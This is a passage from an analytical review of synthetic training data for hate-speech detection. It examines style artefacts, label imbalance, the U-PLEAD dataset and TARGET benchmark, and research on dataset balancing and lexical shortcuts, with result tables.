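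There is less evidence on length. The machine-generated posts that Shen and colleagues collected average 66 words, whereas those in the human datasets that Ghorbanpour and Fraser used average about 30 tokens. The average also varies by generator, from 48 words for GPT-4 to 107 for Dolly2. To establish that synthetic posts are more uniform in length, researchers would have to compare the spread of lengths in synthetic and human posts written for the same purpose.

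Synthetic posts are also easier to classify. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on posts from each of their six models and on human posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. In 46 of the 48 comparisons, the detector did better on the synthetic posts. The human and synthetic posts came from different sources and were labelled by different annotators, so style may not be the only reason. But a classifier trained and tested on synthetic posts could easily score higher than it would on a real platform.

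### When only one class is synthetic

Style strongly predicts the label if all the synthetic posts are abusive, but not if the same generator writes both classes in the same way. *ToxiLab* carries this risk because it generates only harmful posts and adds them to a human dataset containing both classes.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 abusive and 10,000 harmless human posts, and researchers add 5,000 synthetic abusive ones. Abusive posts then make up 60% of the whole dataset but 100% of the synthetic posts. If machine writing were a single recognisable feature, its PMI with the abusive label would be log₂(1 / 0.6), or about 0.74 bits, and its z-score would be about 58. In practice, machine writing is a mixture of many small features, but Münker and colleagues' results show that even word counts can reveal it.

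A classifier that learned this shortcut would treat signs of machine writing as signs of abuse. It could flag a harmless post that its author had polished with a language model. It might also miss more abuse written by people, because human posts in its training data were more often harmless.

No known study directly tests this effect in abuse detection. The closest is *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025), which covers methods for guessing whether a text was in a language model's training data. Researchers usually test these methods on human-written texts from inside and outside the training data, but here they replaced the outside texts with synthetic ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 with human-written outside texts and from 0.02 to 0.93 with texts from GPT-Neo. Many of the methods mistook synthetic text for training data.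 The experiment shows that a difference in source can overwhelm the difference researchers want to measure, but it did not test a classifier trained on mixed data.

A direct test would compare two abuse classifiers trained on the same human posts. The first would also train on synthetic abusive posts, and the second on an equal number of synthetic posts, some abusive and some harmless. If the first flagged many more harmless synthetic posts than the second, it would probably have learned to recognise machine writing.

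*Fight Fire with Fire* avoids the basic problem by adding equal numbers of hateful and harmless synthetic posts. But a separate copy of GPT-2 wrote each class, so the two sets could still differ in style. Filtering can also upset the balance. After Casula's filter, only 2% to 4% of the synthetic posts were labelled hateful. Adding them to the human originals, 26% of which are hateful, would make machine writing a sign that a post is harmless.

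A fully synthetic dataset can have the same problem if it comes from several generators. Shen and colleagues' data shows how closely the generator and the label can be linked:

| Generator | Hateful share, without refusals | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 57 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 50 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 50 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 107 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 48 |
| OPT | 27% | 84 |

A classifier that recognised GPT-3.5's style could predict the label fairly well without understanding the post. Length might also help it, because the two models with the longest outputs wrote mostly non-hateful posts. About 91% of the hateful posts, but only 51% of the others, came from prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. If those prompts changed the writing style, a classifier could learn to detect that style instead of hate. Shen and colleagues built the dataset for testing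 detectors, where these correlations do less harm, but they also suggest using it for training.

### What classifiers learn from synthetic data

Training on synthetic text leaves traces in a classifier's behaviour. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to tell from a classifier's answers whether its training data had included synthetic text. The classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, and emails into spam and ordinary mail. Some had been trained only on human text, and others on synthetic text or a mixture of the two.

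The simplest test for whether a classifier was trained on synthetic text measures its average confidence in the correct labels of 200 synthetic texts. Classifiers trained on synthetic text tend to be more confident. The threshold comes from 20 classifiers trained for this purpose, half of them with synthetic data. The test was right 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate method, which requires full access to the classifier, reached 94.4%.

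The researchers had made sure that both kinds of classifier performed similarly on ordinary test data, so their scores would not have revealed the difference. The result suggests that classifiers learn patterns specific to synthetic text. It does not show that those patterns cause errors on human text, and none of the tasks involved abuse.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested for such errors using a known shortcut. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as in SNLI. Models often assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other, but "The cat chased the dog" does not follow from "The dog chased the cat". Zhang and Pavlick trained versions of Llama 2 on different amounts of human data and then on up to 73,080 synthetic examples. They expected scores to rise on an ordinary test and fall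 on HANS, a test built to expose the shortcut.

This happened clearly for only one of six starting points. HANS scores also dropped for the model with the most human training data, but too unevenly to support a conclusion. Further training on human examples usually gave higher HANS scores than further training on synthetic ones, though the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. When they selected synthetic examples that always followed the shortcut, accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

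Their counts help explain why ordinary synthetic data did so little damage. Complete word overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic examples as in the human ones, but it was only a slightly better shortcut to the label. Of the examples with complete overlap, 89.9% had the label "follows" in the human data, compared with 91.7% in the synthetic data.

This is only partly reassuring for abuse detection, because Zhang and Pavlick's generator had been trained on the human dataset and largely reproduced its patterns. Models with safety training change abusive posts much more than harmless ones, which can create new links between words and labels.

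Casula's classifiers give the most direct evidence on abuse, and they did better than the state of their training data would suggest. These are the macro-F1 scores of RoBERTa classifiers trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus or on Mixtral's paraphrases of it:

| Training data | Same corpus | Tweets on three other topics | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
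| Paraphrases, unfiltered | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Paraphrases, filtered | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |

The unfiltered paraphrases gave by far the best results on the two outside tests, despite their wrong labels. Casula suggests that paraphrasing varied the vocabulary and so made classifiers less dependent on particular words.

The artefacts may also have helped. Classifiers trained on the human posts could rely on slurs, whereas HateCheck mostly uses neutral names for groups, in sentences such as "I hate women". A classifier that has learned to treat "woman" as a sign of hate would catch more of these sentences, but for the wrong reason. The gain disappeared after filtering, which fits this explanation, but filtering also removed most of the hateful examples. Separate results for HateCheck's harmless sentences about the same groups would help test this, because a classifier relying on group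 names would flag many of them.

Another of Casula's experiments shows that a higher score is weak evidence of good data. A classifier trained on 1,000 human posts had an F1 of 0.652 for hateful posts. Adding posts generated by the model T5 raised it to 0.700, and no other purely generated addition raised it further. But the annotators judged none of the T5 posts they sampled from this setting realistic.

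## Can balancing phrases and labels remove phrase shortcuts?

Calabrese and colleagues designed U-PLEAD so that no single phrase would reveal a post's class. Models trained on a mixture of U-PLEAD and human posts were much better at finding spans in unfamiliar combinations than models trained on human posts alone, and slightly better at choosing the class. Some detailed results suggest that balancing weakened a shortcut. But the experiments can't separate the effect of balance from other differences between the training sets, such as the style of the models that wrote U-PLEAD.

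### Combining phrases into plans

The plans behind U-PLEAD's posts consist of labelled spans from PLEAD: targets, hate entities, dehumanising comparisons, threats, negative opinions, phrases that support hate crimes, and phrases that reject what someone else has said. Calabrese and colleagues also collected harmless context by removing the target from harmless posts. For example, the post about the friend's mixed-race little girl supplied "I love it when she comes along with us".

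A grammar, here a set of rules for combining parts, defines which plans are possible. In simplified form:

plan → context + targets + phrases

targets → nothing, or one target or hate entity + targets

phrases → nothing, or one phrase of any kind + phrases

The last two rules can apply repeatedly, so a plan can contain any number of targets and phrases. The grammar also allows any target to go with any phrase, including the unusual pairings that U-PLEAD was meant to supply.

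Five rules determine how often each combination occurs:

- **C1:** Each target, protected or not, appears equally often in every class.
- **C2:** Each comparison, threat, opinion and supportive phrase has the same relative frequency in every class.
- **C3:** Each hate entity appears equally often in every class.
- **C4:** Each phrase of rejection appears equally often in every class.
- **C5:** Each target and hate entity occurs equally often with each comparison, threat, opinion and supportive phrase.

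C1 to C4 are meant to stop a model from predicting the class from one phrase. C5 breaks the links between groups and insults, so that "are parasites" occurs with women as often as with immigrants.

Combining every span in PLEAD with every other would produce far too many plans, so Calabrese and colleagues grouped similar spans and treated each group as one item. They turned the spans into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and grouped spans whose vectors were close. "I want to burn", "burn to the ground" and "burned" formed one cluster of threats. For protected targets they used the group labels already in the data, so "woman", "she" and "her" all counted as women. PLEAD has few hate entities and phrases of rejection, so they had GPT-3.5 suggest more.

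They kept 40 clusters of protected targets, 40 of hate entities and 20 of every other kind, starting with the largest. The simplest dehumanising plan has one protected target and one comparison. With 16 plans for each pair, there are

40 target clusters × 20 comparison clusters × 16 plans = 12,800 plans

The wording can still vary among the 16 plans for a pair, because each plan draws one span from each cluster.

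### Supportive phrases and injected slots

Supportive phrases make the rules hard to satisfy together. "Was right all along" is hateful when said about Hitler, but "Immigrants were right all along" does not break the policy. A plan that contains only a protected target and a supportive phrase therefore always produces a harmless post. If the plan pairs the target with a comparison instead, the post could be either harmful or harmless, because it is dehumanising unless it also rejects the comparison.

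Suppose immigrants appear once with each of the 20 comparisons, 20 threats, 20 opinions and 20 supportive phrases. The 20 plans with supportive phrases are all harmless. To make immigrants equally common in the other classes, all 20 plans with comparisons would have to be labelled dehumanising, all 20 with threats threatening, and all 20 with opinions derogatory. This would leave no room for counter-speech, and every harmless post about immigrants would contain a supportive phrase. A classifier could then learn to treat these phrases as a sign that a post is harmless.

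Calabrese and colleagues solved this with injected slots, which are extra spans that appear in a post without affecting its class. For example, a post that dehumanises immigrants might also mention that the referee was right all along. The supportive phrase then occurs with immigrants in a hateful post. If a target has to occur n times with a supportive phrase, the two can be in the main part of the plan m times, and the phrase can be an injected slot in the other o plans:

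n = m + o

The injected slots must not form a second hateful statement, so the researchers never attach an injected comparison, threat or opinion to a protected target, or an injected supportive phrase to a hate entity. These phrases refer to an unprotected target, to a hate entity where that is harmless, or to nobody in particular. One published plan combines a comparison about a protected target with six injected slots: two opinions, two supportive phrases, a threat and an unprotected target. A post that includes all of this is likely to be long and disjointed, so the researchers left about 70% of the plans without injected slots.

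### How even the balance is

The published counts for each kind of plan give these totals:

| Class | Plans | Plans with a protected target | Plans with a hate entity | Dehumanising comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 38,400 | 38,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Threatening | 38,400 | 38,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Derogation | 38,400 | 38,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Pro hate crime | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
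| Not hateful | 260,000 | 76,800 | 9,600 | 73,600 |
| All | 384,800 | 192,000 | 48,000 | 192,000 |

In PLEAD, 173 of the 174 labelled hate entities are in posts of the pro-hate-crime class, so a name like "Hitler" is enough to predict the class. U-PLEAD's plans balance hate entities exactly, so only a fifth are in that class. The share of comparisons in the dehumanisation class fell almost as much, from 96% in PLEAD to 20% in U-PLEAD.

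Comparisons and protected targets are less evenly balanced than C1 and C2 suggest. Protected targets never occur in the pro-hate-crime class and are twice as common among harmless plans as in each of the other hateful classes. The counts would be equal if plans that pair a protected target with a supportive phrase formed a separate class, because there are also 38,400 of those. Calabrese and colleagues probably balanced the plans this way, although such posts are harmless under the policy.

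As a result, 60% of the plans with a protected target are hateful, compared with 32% of all plans. A classifier could still learn to associate protected groups with hate, but it would have no basis for treating one protected group differently from another. Similarly, 59% of the plans that contain a comparison are hateful, whichever comparison it is.

Injected slots also create a new cue, because 76% of the plans with them are hateful, compared with 15% of the plans without them. Long posts with many unrelated statements are therefore more likely to be hateful than simple ones. A whole-post classifier could use length or incoherence to predict the class, although nobody has tested whether any does.

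Of the 384,800 plans, 364,261 became posts. Long plans were probably more likely to fail, so the posts may be slightly less balanced than the plans. Calabrese and colleagues describe the dataset as "mostly balanced" but do not publish separate counts for the posts.

### The TARGET benchmark

TARGET tests whether models can handle combinations that are absent from U-PLEAD. Its eight tests differ in which part of the post is new. Tests 1 to 4 cover targets, and tests 1b to 4b cover hate entities and support for them. Calabrese and colleagues took most of the new phrases from clusters they had not used for U-PLEAD. They had already used all the protected groups in PLEAD, so they chose new groups, including pregnant people, veterans, Ukrainians and Puerto Ricans. GPT-4o then suggested specific targets, such as "the Wang family" for Taiwanese people, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones.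 They acknowledge that some names are stereotypical.

The finished benchmark has 10,593 posts, each paired with its plan. The abstract gives the total as about 8,000, which matches the paper's rounded figure of 1,000 posts for each of the eight tests. Calabrese and colleagues called the posts "manually validated" in the abstract of an earlier version, but the expert they recruited inspected 100 per test, or 800 in total.

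The expert judged 93.5% of these posts fluent, and all the slot labels were correct in 92.25%. Only 76.25% had the correct class, and 69.5% matched their plan as a whole. GPT-3.5's attempts to soften hateful posts (29.30% of cases) probably explain many of the wrong classes. If the sample is representative, a model that classified every post correctly would agree with the benchmark's labels only about 76% of the time.

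### Recognising threats in new contexts

Calabrese and colleagues first tested a single slot, threats, because annotators agree on threats relatively well. They trained Gemma-2-9B on PLEAD or on a sample of U-PLEAD of similar size, and then tested both versions on both datasets. The F1 scores count correctly labelled words:

| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.82 | 56.60 |
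| U-PLEAD | 73.02 | 76.05 |

The model trained on PLEAD lost 17 points on U-PLEAD, mostly because it missed threats, even though it had seen all of the threatening phrases during training. The researchers conclude that the model had associated the phrases with their usual contexts. This is plausible, but U-PLEAD's posts also differ from PLEAD's in that they come from language models and can contain several unrelated statements. The unfamiliar style and structure could also have caused misses.

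The more informative result is in the other direction, where a model trained only on synthetic posts did almost as well on human posts as one trained on human posts. The small gap may be partly an artefact of the annotation, because PLEAD's annotators marked only one opinion per post and the extra threats the model found were often real. Since U-PLEAD reuses phrases from PLEAD, most threats in the test probably also appeared in the training data. The model had therefore learned to find known threats in human writing from synthetic examples alone, which it could not have done by relying on the generators' style.

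### Performance on human posts

For the full task, Calabrese and colleagues replaced 75%, 90% or 100% of the PLEAD training data with U-PLEAD posts, keeping the total size constant. They trained Gemma and LLaMA-3.1-8B both as whole-post classifiers and as slot-filling models whose spans determine the class. Trained on PLEAD alone, both kinds of model classified more than 75% of PLEAD's test posts correctly. The best earlier score was 57.17%, from a much smaller model.

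With 75% synthetic data, the slot-filling models lost less than 2% and the classifiers about 12%. With 90%, the slot-filling models still scored above 70%, while the classifiers fell further. With purely synthetic data, the slot-filling models lost nearly 30%.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each kind of model learns from. U-PLEAD weakens the links between phrases and classes, so a classifier gets little help from individual phrases. A slot-filling model still gets a consistent signal, because "kill" is always labelled as a threat, whatever the class of the post.

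A change in class proportions may also have contributed to the classifiers' drop in performance, though the paper does not discuss this. About 68% of U-PLEAD's plans are harmless, compared with 25% of PLEAD's posts. In a mixture with 75% synthetic data, roughly 57% of the training posts would be harmless. A classifier trained on this mixture would tend to label too many PLEAD posts harmless, even if it had learned the right rules. Slot-filling models do not learn the class directly, so the change should affect them less.

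Training only on synthetic data worked for threats but failed on the full task. One published example suggests why. A long PLEAD post compares Jews to rats, and models trained with some human data identified this comparison. The model trained only on U-PLEAD produced three separate statements, including a "threat" to "untake the redpill" and an insult to a Filipino girl whose compliment the post quotes. Many of its labels were plausible, but it combined them wrongly. It tended to predict several targets and phrases per post, as in U-PLEAD's longer plans, and adding a small share of human posts seems to have corrected this.

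Calabrese and colleagues did not train a model on the remaining 25% of PLEAD alone, so the small loss with 75% synthetic data does not necessarily mean that U-PLEAD can replace human posts. If such a model did equally well, the synthetic posts would have contributed nothing to performance on human posts. The researchers also did not try adding U-PLEAD to the full PLEAD training set.

Scores on AAA, the test that adds misleading words and frames to a dataset's own posts, are some evidence that the classifiers relied less on shortcuts. Gemma's score as a classifier rose by 5.57 points with 75% synthetic data, and LLaMA's rose by 1.72 points with 90%. The altered posts come from PLEAD, so familiarity with synthetic writing cannot easily explain the gain. However, AAA's misleading words come from the training data. If the researchers recalculated these words for each mixture, balanced data would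 have supplied weaker ones and made the test easier.

The slot-filling models benefited less on AAA. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that these models had become better at spotting slots in disjointed text, including the words that AAA adds. Some of the predictions that AAA counts as errors may be correct. Calabrese and colleagues pointed out when they introduced PLEAD that adding "#kill" to a harmless post about a protected group can turn it into a threat, but AAA still counts the post as harmless.

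### Results on TARGET

On TARGET, the mixture with 75% synthetic data raised class scores by about 3 points and nearly doubled span scores. The overall class score is the geometric mean of the eight test scores:

| Model | Synthetic share | Class score, classifier | Class score, slot filling | Span F1 | All spans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0% | 46.18 | 46.94 | 22.95 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | 75% | 49.22 | 50.34 | 44.98 | 5.91 |
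| Gemma | 90% | 51.53 | 50.51 | 46.53 | 6.06 |
| Gemma | 100% | 41.92 | 46.75 | 44.72 | 5.45 |
| LLaMA | 0% | 46.84 | 46.51 | 22.84 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA | 75% | 49.53 | 49.03 | 44.56 | 5.51 |
| LLaMA | 90% | 47.14 | 47.97 | 45.05 | 5.55 |
| LLaMA | 100% | 43.03 | 47.23 | 45.21 | 5.61 |

Without any training on the task, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and LLaMA scored only 16.94 and 9.57 as classifiers.

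The gain of 3 points depends partly on how the researchers averaged the tests. A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to improvements on the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, the gains at 75% would be 2.3 points for the Gemma classifier and between 0.9 and 1.2 points for the other three models. Gemma's results show where the improvements and losses occurred:

| Test | What is new | Classifier, 0% → 75% | Slot filling, 0% → 75% |
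|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | 50.62 → 53.40 | 56.25 → 60.14 |
| 2 | Comparison, threat or opinion | 56.40 → 56.89 | 60.41 → 59.70 |
| 3 | Rejection, in posts about targets | 59.37 → 70.59 | 75.81 → 63.18 |
| 4 | Target and phrase | 50.62 → 52.50 | 55.41 → 57.44 |
| 1b | Hate entity | 23.97 → 32.71 | 20.86 → 30.89 |
| 2b | Supportive phrase | 55.26 → 44.71 | 55.66 → 59.16 |
| 3b | Rejection, in posts about hate entities | 73.40 → 73.35 | 66.77 → 64.37 |
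| 4b | Hate entity and supportive phrase | 24.80 → 28.51 | 21.29 → 26.90 |

The slot-filling models scored lower on tests 3 and 3b, which contain only counter-speech. LLaMA fell from 68.87 to 63.46 on test 3 and from 64.80 to 53.72 on test 3b. After training on U-PLEAD, the models found more spans in general. If a model finds the target and the insult but misses the rejection, the fixed rule labels the post hateful. A real platform would then remove posts by people arguing against hate.

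Performance on tests 1b and 4b improved the most in relative terms, but their examples are odd. One published post from test 1b treats the ancient philosopher Xenophanes as a hate entity, and one from test 4b does the same with "greeting-master". Few moderators would read "greeting-master is it's definitely ok" as support for hate crimes. Some of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's peculiar labels.

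The classifiers' drop in score on test 2b, which the paper does not discuss, may be a sign that balancing worked. Tests 2b and 4b both use new supportive phrases, but only test 4b uses new hate entities. Without synthetic data, the Gemma classifier scored 30 points higher on test 2b than on test 4b. The gap shrank to 16 points with 75% synthetic data, 13 with 90% and 4 with 100%. LLaMA's gaps were 32, 17, 14 and 4 points. The gap should shrink in this way if the classifiers had been using familiar names as a shortcut and balanced data made those names less useful.

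At 75%, breaking that link made both classifiers better on new entities but worse on familiar ones, where the shortcut had given the right answer. Purely synthetic training nearly closed the gap, but it did so by lowering scores on familiar entities to about 25. The slot-filling models had gaps of more than 25 points throughout, probably because they have to recognise something as a hate entity before they can label it.

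### Balance or familiarity?

The same language models wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET, so models trained on U-PLEAD had an advantage unrelated to balance. They had seen thousands of posts with the same phrasing and the same awkward transitions between unrelated phrases. Calabrese and colleagues did not test the models that had generated the data. This avoids the bias that Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found in machine translation, where models scored higher on test texts they had written themselves, even when prompted to write varied texts. But Gemma and LLaMA could still learn the generators' style from U-PLEAD, and no experiment measured how much this helped them.

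Wrong labels could have had a similar effect. If GPT-3.5 softened hateful posts in U-PLEAD as often as in TARGET, a model trained on U-PLEAD could learn to label softened posts as hateful, and those errors would score as correct on TARGET. Models trained on human data would have no such errors to learn from, and correctly labelling these posts harmless would lower their scores.

The way slot-filling models are scored adds to this advantage. Models trained on U-PLEAD can divide a post into several statements, because injected slots form their own statements. Calabrese and colleagues scored the spans of whichever statement was closest to the correct answer, and counted a hateful post as correctly classified if any statement had the right class. Models trained only on PLEAD normally produce one statement, so they have only one chance to match. A harmless post counts as correct only if every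 statement is harmless, so extra statements are a disadvantage there, which may have contributed to the losses on tests 3 and 3b.

U-PLEAD also contains structures that PLEAD lacks. It has 2,400 plans in which someone rejects support for a hate entity, whereas PLEAD has only one hate entity in a harmless post. Gemma's span score on test 3b rose from 8.29 to 50.02, but a synthetic dataset with these structures and unbalanced phrases might have produced much of the same gain.

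Some results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. If it were the main cause of the higher class scores, training only on synthetic data should have produced the best ones, but both classifiers trained that way did worse on TARGET than classifiers trained only on PLEAD. The span scores are less clear. They were about equally high with 75%, 90% and 100% synthetic data, which balance, familiarity or wider coverage could each explain.

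The results on human-written posts are the best evidence that models learned more than the generators' style. A threat labeller trained only on U-PLEAD worked on PLEAD, and slot-filling models kept almost all of their performance when human posts made up only a quarter of their training data. These results show that what the models learned transfers to human posts, but they don't show that phrase shortcuts were removed. PLEAD's test posts contain the same links between phrases and classes as its training posts, so a model without these shortcuts would score no higher on them.

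Training on a mix of human and synthetic posts might let a model keep its shortcuts. In the human posts, "are parasites" nearly always goes with dehumanisation, while in the synthetic posts it occurs in every class. A model that can recognise synthetic writing could use the shortcut on human posts and ignore it on synthetic ones. It would then do well on both PLEAD and TARGET but still misjudge real posts with unusual pairings of phrase and label. The AAA results give some reason to doubt that the classifiers do this, but nobody has tested it directly.

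The same uncertainty affects an experiment on sentence pairs by Román Jaimes. GPT-5-mini edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs so that the correct label changed while the second sentence stayed the same. Among pairs containing "nobody is", the share labelled as contradictions fell from 100% to 50%. After further training on the balanced pairs, a model got both versions of a pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by 5.3 points, but only by 1.0 when half of the training data was randomly chosen original pairs. However, the test pairs came from the same process. Whenever "nobody is" appeared, the human-written version was a contradiction and the edited version was not, so a model could still predict the label by recognising GPT-5-mini's edits.

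Researchers would need a second synthetic dataset to isolate the effect of balance. It would come from the same generators and have the same structures and class proportions, but its phrases would be distributed as in PLEAD. Zhang and Pavlick used a similar design when they drew random and deliberately biased training sets from one model's output, along with human sets of the same sizes. Using a different generator for the test posts would also help. Zhang and colleagues found that texts about Muslims from the eight models behind *PersonaHate* overlapped only partly, so familiarity with one model's style would be less useful on posts from another.

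The new test should still include human posts. *SHELF* (2026) cites a study by Gill and colleagues in which machine-written versions of two reading tests met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the originals. One option is to swap the groups in PLEAD's test posts and relabel the posts under the policy. This would create unusual pairings without introducing a language model's style.

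*On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) contains the closest existing comparison. Casula and Tonelli added as many as 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 human-written ones. In one version, they requested equal numbers of posts about each of seven kinds of identity, such as religion and age, among both hateful and harmless posts. In the other, they did not mention identity. They repeated this with six language models and two ways of generating posts for each.

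The evenly distributed version had the higher F1 for hate in only 6 of the 12 comparisons on human posts from the same source as the training data. On HateCheck's test sentences, it did better for most groups in 11 of the 12. With Llama 3.1, for example, the score for sentences about Muslims was 0.419 with the even distribution and 0.285 without it. This fits Calabrese and colleagues' results, where balance helped more on unusual tests than on familiar data. But Casula and Tonelli balanced only the groups they asked the models to write about, not the insults, and the models often wrote about a different group.

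They also tried a method that needs much less computation: randomly deleting, swapping or inserting words in the human posts, or replaces words with synonyms. Classifiers trained with these altered posts had a higher overall F1 for hate than any trained with generated posts (0.714 against at most 0.709). They also did better on HateCheck for all seven groups, scoring 0.546 on sentences about Muslims. Some of the benefit of synthetic posts may therefore come simply from varying the training text, so U-PLEAD's gains would be more convincing if they were compared with a baseline like this.

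## Why can shortcuts survive in balanced data?

Balancing single words or phrases does not balance their combinations, and a model can use those combinations as shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this problem has no complete solution, because balancing too little leaves some shortcuts in the data and balancing everything leaves a model nothing to learn from.

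### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

The argument starts from Gardner and colleagues' strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse the word's meaning. Context can also reverse the meaning of a phrase, since "very good" is praise but "not very good" is not. Anyone who accepts the argument for single words must therefore accept it for pairs of words, and then for longer phrases.

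Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could label all four texts correctly by learning that "not" reverses the adjective, or by memorising the four pairs. These two approaches give different results only on new texts. Given "not very good", the memorising model finds the pair "very good" and answers "positive". Given "good" alone, it has no memorised pair to match and has to guess.

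U-PLEAD contains a pattern of this kind. Calabrese and colleagues balanced individual supportive phrases, such as "was right all along", but not the number of supportive phrases per post. By their published counts, 18% of the 105,600 plans with exactly one supportive phrase are hateful, and all 67,200 plans with two are hateful. A classifier that could recognise these phrases could identify more than half of the hateful plans by counting the phrases, without working out whom the post attacks. Nobody has tested whether classifiers do this.

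Researchers could balance pairs of words too, but longer combinations could still predict the label. To balance "very good", they would add negative texts that contain it, such as "not very good", and those three words would then predict a negative label. If the longest text in a dataset has n words and researchers balance every combination of up to n words, even a complete text does not predict its label, so a model could not learn the task from the data.

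No one balances data that far, so this point is theoretical. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts while leaving enough to learn from. They also accept that partial balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise.

### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested what balancing single words achieves in practice. They used SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, and two similar datasets, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. No single word should determine the answer in any of the three datasets.

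The researchers kept every training example but gave each one a weight, which determined how much it counted during training. They looked for weights that would satisfy this equation for every common word w and every label y:

(weight of examples with w and label y) / (weight of all examples with w) = 1 / (number of labels)

SNLI has 3,866 such words, and most sentences contain several of them, so the weights could only come close. The table gives the average gap between a label's share among examples with a given word, or pair of neighbouring words, and its share overall:

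| Dataset | Single words, before → after | Word pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

The weights made single words more balanced but word pairs less balanced. The method made even single words less balanced on a fourth dataset, MNLI, so the researchers left it out of the next step.

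They then trained RoBERTa three times on each version of the data. To measure bias, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistic for each label and split the test examples containing them into those with the word's usual label and those with a different one. A model that ignores these associations should be equally accurate on both sets. For each trained model, they calculated the probability p that chance alone would produce higher accuracy on the usual-label examples by at least the observed margin.

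Reweighting the data weakened the evidence of bias on SNLI and QQP but left it very strong. The highest p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻²³ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on QQP. The evidence disappeared only on QNLI, where it had been weak with the original data (p between 0.006 and 0.05).

These values show how certain we can be that the bias exists, not how large it is. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, in which case even an unbiased model would do worse on them.

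One possible source of the remaining bias is RoBERTa's pretraining on large amounts of general text. Serrano and colleagues checked this by training LSTMs, an older type of network, on the three datasets alone. All the LSTMs were biased, whether or not the data was reweighted. On reweighted QNLI, where RoBERTa showed no clear bias, the LSTM's p was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pretraining is therefore not necessary for the bias and may have protected against it on QNLI, although the researchers trained only one LSTM per version.

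They suggest three other explanations. The first is a lack of variety. In SNLI, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Balancing the three labels for this word alone would require weighting each of those 13 about 364 times as heavily as a contradiction. A model could still memorise the 13 examples without learning how "nobody" works in other sentences.

Poor-quality examples could add to this. SNLI's first sentences are photo captions, which seldom reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so second sentences containing "favorite" are usually neither implied nor contradicted. The few with another label may be strange or wrong, and reweighting makes them count more. Finally, a model could use the stronger correlations in word pairs to learn the same associations that reweighting removed from single words.

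Generating posts deals with the first problem better than reweighting does, because a language model can write many new examples of a rare combination. But it may make the second problem worse, because unusual combinations are hard to turn into natural posts. An expert who inspected a set of TARGET posts found the wrong class in almost a quarter of them.

### The words between the phrases

A generator given balanced phrases still adds its own words to connect them. If those words differ between hateful and harmless posts, they become cues to the label, and balancing the planned phrases cannot remove them.

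The best evidence that this happens comes from sentence pairs. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowd workers had followed for SNLI. For each photo caption, the model wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each caption therefore appeared equally often with each label, so only the model's sentence could reveal the label.

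A BERT classifier that saw only those sentences was right 86% to 96% of the time, although chance accuracy was one third. The figure for sentences written by people was 72%. A simple word-counting model exceeded 60% using only ten words.

Some of the words that predict a label follow naturally from the request. In Mistral's data, 98% of the sentences with "may" had the label "might be true". Other links are less obvious. In GPT-4's data, 89% of the sentences with "for" and 82% of those with "from" also had the label "might be true", perhaps because the model added details about purpose or origin that the caption did not mention. GPT-4 also used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict a caption about another activity.

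The prompts for U-PLEAD did not name the class, but they described each phrase's role, so the generator could distinguish an attack from a rejection of one. It might have written attacks bluntly and rejections with more hedging. GPT-3.5's tendency to soften hateful posts could have the opposite effect. If a softened post keeps its hateful label, a classifier could learn to associate disclaimers with hate. Training a classifier on U-PLEAD with all the requested phrases blanked out would test directly for such wording cues, but no one has published this test.

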